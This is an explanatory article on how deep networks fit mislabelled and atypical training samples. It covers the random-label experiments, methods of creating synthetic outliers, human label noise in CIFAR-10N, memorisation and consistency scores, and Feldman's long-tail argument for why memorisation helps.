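# How deep networks fit mislabelled and outlying training samples

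## What it means to fit an outlier, and what a different computation would be

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. In image classification, each example, or training sample, is a picture paired with a label such as "cat" or "ship". Some labels are wrong because people and web searches supply them quickly and in large numbers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupted. Other samples have the right label but look unlike almost everything else in their class.

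An outlier is a training sample that the pattern shared by the other samples does not predict. A network fits an outlier when it outputs the label given in the training set, whether or not that label is correct. By the end of training, large networks usually fit nearly all their outliers, and they often still do well on new images. It is less clear how a trained network computes its answer for an outlier, and in particular whether it does so differently than for a normal sample.

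### From picture to label

An image network receives a picture as a grid of numbers and transforms it in stages called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a non-linear rule, most often one that turns negative values into zero. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, write the second layer as z₂ = F₂(z₁; θ₂), where z₁ is the first layer's output and θ₂ is the second layer's weights. Each entry of z₂ comes from one neuron, and its value for a given picture is called the neuron's activation. Many image networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the whole picture. The outputs of one filter make up a channel, which researchers usually treat as a single unit.

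The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label, and the difference between that logit and the next highest is the margin. If a picture of a cat gets a logit of 4 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0 for each of eight other classes, the network outputs "cat" with a margin of 1.5. Softmax, the usual way to turn logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. In this example it gives 73% for "cat" and 16% for "dog".

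Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the given labels. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. For the picture above, it is 0.31 if the given label is "cat" and 1.81 if it is "dog". Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the weights, L the loss and η the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of samples (stochastic gradient descent), and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

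The loss does not account for whether a label is correct. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", every training step that includes it pushes the dog logit up and the cat logit down by changing the same weights the network uses to classify correctly labelled cats. With enough weights and enough steps, the network learns to classify this cat as "dog" and the others as "cat", but the training procedure does not specify how it makes that distinction.

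### The random-label experiment

The historical starting point is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks on it using the same settings as before. Although the labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks below ran without the usual devices against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, and all reached 100% accuracy on the training set with the true labels.

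| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

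Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, again about what guessing gives. The same network reached 59.80% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also fit their training data when the photographs were replaced with random pixels.

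In a condition closer to ordinary data, Zhang and colleagues randomised a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, varying it from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. A network trained on a half-corrupted set therefore learns some of the real pattern and also reproduces thousands of labels that contradict it.

The experiment exposed a weakness in a family of mathematical guarantees. One of these uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions available to a model can match random labels of +1 and −1. A low value guarantees similar accuracy on training data and new data, but for networks that match random labels perfectly the value is close to its maximum of 1, so the guarantee does not apply. Assuming that training reaches only the simple functions a network can represent does not restore the guarantee,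 because random labels should then have produced high training error, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. Networks can still generalise, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the result as showing that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the result never required rethinking generalisation. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with its low-order terms and uses the high-order ones only when needed, yet it can also pass through pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical model with no trained layers, reproduces the partly corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment, with a perfect fit to the training labels and a gradual loss of test accuracy. Wilson concludes that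 a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is enough to explain the phenomenon. This seems right as far as it goes. It also implies that a network's ability to fit outliers is not evidence of a store of exceptions or a switch, since the polynomial has neither.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that networks fit the noisy part "using brute-force", but they measured accuracies and training times, which cannot show what happens inside a network. They also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n samples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 at the size they used, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of what their smallest network had. Their construction orders the samples along one direction and adds one neuron per sample, which corrects the earlier neurons' output for that sample. This proves that a solution exists,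 but not that gradient descent finds anything like it.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks fit real data the way they fit noise. If a network stored samples by brute force, it should fit all of them equally well, whatever their content. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded which samples it classified correctly. With real data, it classified many samples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With random-pixel inputs, the differences between samples were no larger than chance would produce. The network evidently fits real data using shared patterns, which some samples match better than others.

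Even when labels are random, a network does not learn each sample independently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on random labels for subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy. The count fell as the set grew, from just under 60 epochs for 3,125 images to about 36 for all 50,000, according to their fitted curve. If the network stored each sample independently, the number of other samples should make no difference. They also trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same random labels. All 20 agreed on the training images and disagreed, with growing confidence, on new ones. This rules out the possibility that every network answers with the label of the nearest training image by some common measure of distance, but each network could still have its own look-up scheme.

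### Three kinds of outlier

In ordinary data outliers are a minority, and they are outliers for different reasons. A mislabelled sample has a wrong given label. In a standard collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, turned up "Lacks depth" with the label "positive". An atypical sample has the right label but few or no companions, like a horse photographed against the sky when most horses stand on grass. Researchers also make artificial outliers that no pattern could predict, such as a grid of random pixels with an arbitrary label. (A real photograph whose label a researcher has flipped on purpose counts as mislabelled.)

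These cases differ in what the shared pattern implies about the sample. For a mislabelled image of a cat, the pattern strongly favours "cat", and the network has to counteract it to fit the given label. For an atypical sample, the pattern may not favour any particular label. Random pixels have no true label, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network still computes one.

Mislabelled and rare samples differ in how quickly a network forgets them. In a 2022 study, Maini and colleagues trained networks on half of a dataset, continued training on the other half, and recorded when the networks forgot samples from the first half. The networks forgot mislabelled samples quickly and rare ones slowly, but they also quickly forgot some correctly labelled samples. In a task with only horses and aeroplanes, horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds were among the first forgotten.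 The network apparently relied on the background, so a correctly labelled horse against the sky resembled a mislabelled aeroplane.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in their survey *Memorization in deep learning* that many papers use "memorisation" for any learning or fitting. In the narrower, more useful sense, a network memorises a sample if it predicts the given label only because that sample was in the training set. Researchers score this by comparing networks trained with and without the sample. A network may fit an image of an unusual horse without memorising it, if the other horses in the training set are enough for it to predict the label.

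### Three candidate answers

A trained network could output "dog" for the mislabelled cat in at least three ways.

To fit a cat picture mislabelled "dog", the network might use a separate look-up, in which some part of it recognises this particular picture and retrieves "dog" without using the computation that classifies other cats. Or it might override its normal computation, so that the middle layers work out "cat" as they would for any cat and a later part of the network pushes "dog" above it. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of small language models trained partly on wrong answers, calls these two possibilities switching mechanisms and selective outputting. The third possibility is that no part of the network is devoted to outliers. Training has slightly shifted many weights in the same neurons that classify normal cats, and for this one picture the shifts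 add up to "dog".

Two kinds of test can help show whether a network fits outliers with a different computation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer to see what it can predict from them. In an ablation, researchers switch off part of the network, for example by setting a channel to zero, and see which predictions change.

| | Separate look-up | Normal computation, then override | Small changes spread over shared parts |
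|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the true label of a mislabelled sample | Fails from the layer where the look-up takes over | Succeeds in the middle layers, until the override acts | Succeeds less and less from layer to layer, with no sharp break |
| Ablation of the few parts that matter most for outliers | Outliers lose their given labels; normal samples keep theirs | Outliers revert to their true labels; normal samples keep theirs | No small set of parts affects outliers alone |
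| Ablation of parts that normal samples need | Outliers keep their given labels | Outliers suffer if the override makes use of the normal result | Outliers and normal samples both suffer |

Real results tend to be less clear than these predictions. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that their probes beat chance even on untrained networks with random weights, so a probe's accuracy on a trained network should be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one. Their probes also recovered the true labels of new pictures from networks trained on corrupted labels, often more accurately than the networks' own outputs did, which shows that useful features survive such training. Finding out whether a network computes "cat" for a training picture of a cat that it has learned to call "dog" requires probing the network on that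 picture.

Ablations also mislead because a sample with a thin margin will change its label under almost any disturbance. In the 2023 study, Maini and colleagues found that switching off a handful of channels changes the prediction for a typical mislabelled sample, and that changing the prediction for a correctly labelled one takes more. This looks like evidence of a small look-up, but a fair test would compare outliers with normal samples of equal margin. The label that appears after the ablation is weak evidence too. If the network was overriding its normal computation, the prediction should return to "cat", but disabling a look-up might also let the normal computation take over again.

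More than one of these candidates can be true. An override describes what the network computes and in what order, while spread-out changes describe where the difference is, so many small shifts in late layers could amount to an override. Du and colleagues report both in their small models. They find traces of the correct answer midway through the network, and a wrong answer that depends on many parts at once. They treat whether the network uses a look-up or distributed storage as a separate question with its own test. A look-up should fail outright when an ablation removes part of its key, whereas distributed storage should only get weaker.

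Networks may not all fit outliers in the same way. A network trained only on random labels has no normal computation to bypass or override, so this most famous version of the experiment is the least informative about mechanism, and it is better to build on the version with partly corrupted labels. The mechanism may also depend on the network's size. Arpit and colleagues found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it took a larger network to reach the best accuracy on new digits when the training set contained noise. They suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data, although they saw no such relation between noise and network size for random labels on CIFAR-10. If they are right about MNIST, a wide network could fit a mislabelled digit using neurons that do little else, while a narrow one would have to use neurons that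 it also needs for the other digits.

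## How researchers make outliers for experiments

To study how a network fits outliers, a researcher has to know which training samples are outliers and what their labels should be. Large real-world datasets seldom provide this. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a noise rate of roughly 38% for Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures of clothes from the web. That figure is an estimate from a checked subset, and most of the other images have no verified label. Most experiments therefore start from a clean dataset and corrupt a known part of it. The type of corruption determines what the network can use to fit the outliers, and so what the experiment can show.

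### Flipped labels

The simplest method is to give some of the pictures random labels without changing the pictures themselves. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that this method is so common because a network can predict a random label correctly only by memorising it, apart from lucky guesses. To fit a cat labelled "dog", the network has to use something that distinguishes the picture from those of other cats, such as an odd background or a chance arrangement of pixels. Du and colleagues apply the same method to arithmetic by giving some sums random answers.

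Networks still make some use of shared patterns when all the labels are random. Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starts on real images with random labels, and some images were consistently easier to fit than others.

Researchers randomise labels in two ways, and confusing them gives the wrong noise rate. Zhang and colleagues picked each label with probability p and redrew it uniformly from all the classes, so a redrawn label is sometimes the true one. With K classes, the actual noise rate is p(K − 1)/K. If a researcher redraws 20% of the labels over ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels are correct, so only 18% of all labels are wrong. To get 20% wrong, the researcher has to redraw 22.2%. Other researchers draw only from the wrong classes, which makes the stated rate exact. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) does this, and so does *Fisher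 information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), which corrupts 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10.

When 20% of labels are redrawn uniformly over ten classes, about a tenth of the redrawn labels happen to be correct, so only about 18% of all labels are wrong. Researchers should remove the correctly labelled samples from the "corrupted" set before measuring anything, because they can distort conclusions about mechanism. A network that reproduces every given label will output the true label for about 10% of the "corrupted" samples, which could be mistaken for evidence that its normal computation still affects how it handles mislabelled samples.

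Flipping a label also removes a correct sample as it adds a wrong one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues separated these two effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled samples and adding randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one on MNIST, about 11 labels in 101 are right, compared with 10.1 by chance. A small convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct samples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. When accuracy falls at higher noise rates, the fall can therefore reflect the loss of correct samples as well as any harm from fitting outliers.

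Some researchers flip labels only between similar classes, for example from "truck" to "automobile". The network can then learn that trucks are sometimes labelled as automobiles, but nothing in a picture shows which trucks have the wrong label. Flipping labels cannot test how networks fit atypical samples, because those samples have correct labels.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) use a newer method that keeps every sample's true label and adds a second, random one. An extra output layer learns to predict the random labels from the activations of the network's last internal layer, while the rest of the network trains only on the true labels. They tried this on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted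 about 70% of the random labels. It failed to fit them when attached to the same network with untrained weights, so training must have made the activations more specific to individual samples. But the rest of the network never has to output a random label, so the method cannot show how the network would fit a label that contradicts the picture.

### Noise images and borrowed images

Some researchers replace the image as well as the label. Zhang et al. and Arpit et al. drew pixel values from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the real dataset, and Bernstein et al. added 500 such images with random labels to CIFAR-10. A noise image contains no real object, such as a cat, whose features conflict with the label. The network can also recognise all the noise images by the lack of any relation between neighbouring pixels, and then tell them apart by their individual pixel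 values.

Zhang and colleagues saw networks start to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. They suggested that noise images might be easier to fit because they lie further apart than photographs of the same class. A rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, two noise images are about 0.25 × √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 20 apart. Almost no pair is much closer than that, whereas photographs can have close neighbours.

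Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images from different sources to the CIFAR-10 training data, then tested the network on normal photographs. Noise images had no appreciable effect on accuracy at any ratio they tried, whereas mislabelled CIFAR-10 images steadily lowered it.

When the outliers are noise images with assigned labels, an experiment cannot show whether the network overrides its normal answer or looks up a stored label, because the network has no normal answer for noise. Noise images can also mislead a researcher looking for where the network stores its outliers, because a channel that matters only for these images may detect noise without holding any information about which label goes with which image. Testing the channel on noise images outside the training set would help to separate these possibilities.

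Images from another dataset are a compromise. When Rolnick and colleagues took images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy dropped about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. The borrowed photographs contain ordinary edges, textures and objects, so the network can process them with features it already has. How far each image is an outlier depends partly on the label it happens to get. A CIFAR-100 wolf fits the pattern rather well if it is labelled "dog", but not if it is labelled "ship". None of the ten labels is right for a wolf, so researchers cannot test whether the network still computes the right one. The labels also need to be random, because consistent labels can give the network a new pattern to learn. This happens in *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning* (2020), where Theunissen, Davel and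 Barnard swap in the same kind of foreign object throughout a class and keep the class label.

### Near-copies

A much harsher method adds a slightly altered copy of a training picture with a random label, while keeping the original in the training set with its own label. Both pictures share any odd background, so the network can tell them apart only by the small alteration.

The cost shows up in how steeply the network's output has to change. Let m(x) be the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" when the input is x. Suppose the original is a cat with m = +2, and the network fits its copy as a dog with m = −2. If the distance between the two pictures is 0.5, the average slope of m along the straight line between them is

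|m(x) − m(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ = 4 / 0.5 = 8.

The slope must reach at least 8 somewhere on that line, and higher if the network fits both labels with larger margins. For two unrelated pictures that are 10 apart, the same change in m needs an average slope of only 0.4.

The slope measures how much the network amplifies the difference between the original and the copy, which enters the first layer as a tiny change in the pixels and must leave the last layer as a large change in the logits. Each layer can enlarge the difference by some factor, and the overall slope cannot exceed the product of these factors. Ten layers that each enlarge it by 1.23 are enough for a slope of about 8. The network can therefore fit even a near-copy without a special layer or dedicated detector, but it must magnify a difference that it would normally ignore.

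An ordinary flipped label does not require this, because the mislabelled cat already differs from other cats in thousands of pixel values, and the network only has to give weight to that large difference. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report measurements that support this. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, first with the original labels and then with random ones. They measured distance as the largest change in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figures below can't be compared with the distances of 0.5 and 10 above. The last column shows a change of 4 in m divided by each distance, and the last row adds a hypothetical near-copy for comparison.

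| CIFAR-10 images with different labels | Distance | Average slope needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the nearest, original labels | 0.479 | 8.4 |
| Mean distance to the nearest, random labels | 0.476 | 8.4 |
| Closest pair, original labels | 0.212 | 19 |
| Closest pair, random labels | 0.125 | 32 |
| Near-copy with no colour value changed by more than 0.031 | 0.031 | 129 |

Randomising every label in CIFAR-10 hardly changes the typical pixel distance between images with different labels, though the closest such pair is nearer together. But the layers of a trained network may map pictures of cats close together, and later layers might then still have to amplify small differences to fit a mislabelled cat. *Distribution of Classification Margins (2021)* reports a sign of this in networks trained entirely on random labels. With their weights scaled to a standard size, these networks had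 much smaller margins than networks trained on true labels, and they reached a low loss only with larger weights.

Normally trained networks can be steep, but only in certain directions. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way, then attacked it by searching for the most damaging changes of at most 0.031 per colour value. Its accuracy on new pictures fell from 93.81% to 0.00%. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that random changes five times as large as a successful attack typically altered the prediction for fewer than 5% of images. To fit a near-copy made with a random alteration, a network would therefore have to become steep in a direction where it is normally almost flat. If the researcher used an attack to choose the alteration, the network might fit the copy without changing much.

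Published experiments that train networks on slightly altered copies with random labels are very scarce, so the case rests mostly on the slope calculation. The nearest equivalent is the work of Rolnick and colleagues, who in most of their experiments repeated the same image once with its correct label and many times with random ones. Because these copies are identical, no slope is steep enough to separate them, and the best a network can do is assign each label a probability that matches how often it occurs. On a subset of MNIST with 2,500 clean labels, Rolnick and colleagues compared putting the random labels on repeated images with putting them on new ones, and accuracy on unseen digits was essentially the same. This suggests that contradictory copies harm learning of the general pattern no more than new images with random labels do, but the experiment did not test how a network would separate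 copies that differ slightly.

Near-copies also occur by accident. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a group of ImageNet pictures that all show the same stereo equipment, some labelled "CD player" and others "cassette player". Yang and colleagues found the same picture of a house number twice in a standard dataset, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. A proper experiment would need many such pairs, and should also include altered copies that keep the original's label. Without those copies, it would be hard to separate the effect of showing a picture twice from the effect of giving it conflicting labels.

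### Human errors

People do not mislabel pictures at random. For CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images. Taking the majority vote makes 9.03% of the labels wrong, taking one worker's label for each image makes 17% to 18% wrong, and choosing a wrong label wherever any worker gave one makes 40.21% wrong. Because the original labels are available, researchers can study real mistakes while knowing the right answers.

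Workers' labelling mistakes depend on what is in the picture. They often confused trucks with automobiles and labelled deer as horses. To see whether the errors depended on more than the class, Wei and colleagues used the activations of a trained network to sort the images of each class into five groups by visual similarity. The groups had different patterns of error. When they made synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes, the patterns were nearly the same across groups.

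Wei and colleagues report that networks trained on CIFAR-10N memorised human errors more easily than these matched synthetic ones. However, they count a picture as memorised if the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. This definition is loose because it measures confidence, and a network can be confident about a picture it has never seen.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, applied a stricter test. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a different random part of a chosen set of samples each time, and compared the predictions for each sample between networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. Training on the sample more often made little difference for synthetic errors, frequently because the networks failed to learn the wrong label even when the sample was included. Human errors were more often memorised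 in this stricter sense, which supports Wei and colleagues. But for a noticeable number of human errors, the networks predicted the wrong label without having trained on the sample. Many of these pictures formed tight groups, such as deer that workers had called horses (some may really be moose). The networks had learned the mistake from similar pictures with the same wrong label, so these samples are hardly outliers.

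Studies disagree on whether real errors do more harm than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues found that networks given standard training had test accuracies 4 to 9 percentage points lower with human errors than with matched synthetic ones. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for errors from the web. They replaced correct training images with wrong results from image searches and kept the labels. Networks trained from scratch on photographs of cars reached a best accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with uniformly flipped labels, averaged over ten noise rates from 0% to 80%. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) likewise reports that models trained on text generalise better under real errors than under uniform ones.

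The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. Uniform flips can relabel a sports car as any other model, whereas a wrong search result often resembles the class it is labelled as. Wei and colleagues matched the confusions between classes, so their comparison isolates the additional effect of errors that cluster among similar pictures. Web errors also include pictures of things outside the dataset's classes. Like Rolnick's borrowed images, these may contradict the main pattern less directly.

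Artificial outliers are still better for working out a mechanism, because the researcher knows that nothing in the picture predicts the given label. Du and colleagues defend their synthetic tasks in a similar way, arguing that real data can contain shortcuts that make it hard to tell what a model is computing. Results from artificial outliers should carry over best to careless mistakes, some of which seem to be present in CIFAR-10N. Wei and colleagues describe its errors as a mixture of frequent confusions between similar classes and a low rate of nearly uniform errors among the other classes. If several workers have mislabelled similar deer as horses, there may be no special computation to find for any one of these deer, since the network can predict "horse" from the features they share.

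## Measuring memorisation of one sample, and why rare samples need it

A network may classify one of the mislabelled deer pictures as a horse because it learned the label from that picture or from similar ones. Its accuracy on the training set is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to train the network again without the picture and check whether it still predicts "horse" for it.

### The memorisation score

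Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a definition. Let S be the training set, xᵢ one of its pictures, yᵢ that picture's given label, and h the network that comes out of training. The memorisation score of sample i is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without sample i].

The probabilities reflect chance in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose networks trained with a picture predict its given label 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 12% of the time. The score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86, so the prediction depends mostly on having trained on that picture. For a typical cat picture, the two figures might be 100% and 99%, which gives 0.01. A sample that the network never fits also scores about zero, so a low score does not always mean that a sample is easy.

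Applying the definition directly would take too much computing. Estimating one score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 networks, so leaving out each of 50,000 samples in turn would take five million. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. For each sample, they took the success rate of the networks trained on it and subtracted the success rate of the networks not trained on it. Every network contributes to every sample's score, so the number of networks no longer has to grow with the dataset. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. Out of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on a given sample and 1,200 are not, so the standard error of the 0.86 in the example is about 0.01.

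On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) scored above 0.25, Feldman and Zhang's threshold for significance. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe CIFAR-100 as having very few wrong labels, if any. Most of the high-scoring images must therefore have correct labels that are hard to predict from the other training images.

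The score can miss memorisation when a sample has a near-copy. Suppose the picture in the example has a near-copy with the same label, and training on either one is enough to fit both. Leaving out one picture then changes nothing, so its score is zero by the definition. Feldman and Zhang's estimate would be higher, because about 30% of the networks trained without the picture were also trained without the near-copy. The success rate without the picture is then 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 12% ≈ 72%, and the estimated score is 0.26. Becker and colleagues raise a related objection, that the score really measures how well a network generalises to a sample from the rest of the training set, so two unusual but similar samples can both score low even if the network has memorised them.

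### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, concentrate on networks that have not seen the sample, and follow their success rate as the training set grows:

C(x, y; n) = Pr[h(x) = y after training on n random samples other than (x, y)].

The average of C over different training-set sizes is the consistency score, or C-score. The scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from training 2,000 networks at each size, with sizes from 10% to 90% of the dataset. If networks fit all their training samples, the memorisation score at a given size is 1 − C. In the example above, C is 0.12 and the memorisation score is 0.86 rather than 0.88, because 2% of the networks trained on the picture fail to fit it.

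C changes with n differently for different samples, which a single score does not show. Networks recognise an ordinary chair after training on a small dataset, but they may still misclassify an iron throne after training on a large one. More data makes the networks worse at classifying some ambiguous images, and their success rate can fall below chance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to children who learn that past tenses end in "-ed" and start saying "goed".

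The same difference should appear between kinds of outlier. A network can only guess the label of a picture that resembles nothing else, so C should stay near chance. For a cat labelled "dog" among thousands of correctly labelled cats, C should fall towards zero as the network gives "cat" a higher probability. With 100 classes, though, chance is only 1%, so both pictures get a memorisation score close to 1.

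### Feldman's long-tail argument

Statisticians traditionally advise against fitting isolated samples that the rest of the data does not support. They penalise complex models so that such samples have little effect. Feldman argues that this is a mistake when the data contains many rare kinds of example.

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. Many subpopulations will have exactly one sample in the training set. If the label of such a sample can't be predicted from the rest of the data, the network has to memorise the label to classify the sample correctly.

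The benefit of fitting a subpopulation's only training sample depends on how common the subpopulation is. If it makes up about 1/n of all data, fitting the sample lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, fitting the sample barely lowers the error. The training set contains one sample from the subpopulation in either case, so the two cases can't be distinguished during training. In this model, fitting a useless sample barely raises the error, whereas skipping a useful one raises it by about 1/n, so it is best to fit both.

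In one of Feldman's examples, the training set has 10,000 samples. Half of all data comes from 5,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million extremely rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. On average, about 1,840 of the rare subpopulations and 5,000 of the extremely rare ones appear exactly once in training. The 1,840 rare subpopulations supply 18.4% of new data. If there are two possible labels and the learner guesses instead of memorising, it gets half of these new samples wrong, and its error rises by 9.2 percentage points. The 5,000 extremely rare subpopulations supply only 0.005% of new data, so memorising their samples barely affects the error. Of the training samples that are the only one from their subpopulation, only 27% are therefore worth fitting.

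Feldman's general result uses the quantity

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among n samples. Dividing the two averages gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ for every single sample it fails to fit.

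In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

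The argument assumes that a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If all subpopulations are either much more common or much rarer than that, Feldman shows that not fitting single samples adds negligible error. The argument also assumes that the learner cannot work out a single sample's label from the other samples and does not know in advance which subpopulations are common.

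The most important assumption for mechanism is what Feldman calls coupling, which means that fitting a sample also changes the network's predictions for other members of its subpopulation. Without coupling, a learner could fit its whole training set with a look-up that matches only those exact pictures, which would not improve its predictions for new pictures from the long tail of rare subpopulations. If fitting an unusual horse helps a network with new horses of the same kind, the network must have linked the label to features that the new pictures share.

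The argument covers a wrong label only when it belongs to a single sample and is still the most likely label given everything else the learner knows. If a cat labelled "dog" belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled cats, the learner can infer the right label from the others, and Feldman accepts that memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also warns that memorising errors may hurt performance when the noise rate is high.

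Networks fit such cats anyway. Feldman's explanation is that people have tuned training procedures on benchmarks with few wrong labels, most of them on unusual pictures, where fitting aggressively helps. On this view, networks fit randomly flipped labels as a side effect of an approach that works well on ordinary data. This is a plausible account of why people use learners that fit everything, but it doesn't explain how a network fits any particular sample.

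### Evidence that memorised samples help

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by extending their memorisation score to pairs of pictures. To measure a training picture's influence on a test picture, they took the success rate on the test picture for networks trained on the training picture and subtracted the rate for networks trained without it. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

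| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test pictures that depend on one training picture only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs involve 964 training images. Removing these lowered test accuracy by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Feldman and Zhang also removed all images with memorisation scores above various thresholds, and this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random images.

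Some of these pairs are artefacts, since those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike, as the theory predicts. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* counts the results as further support.

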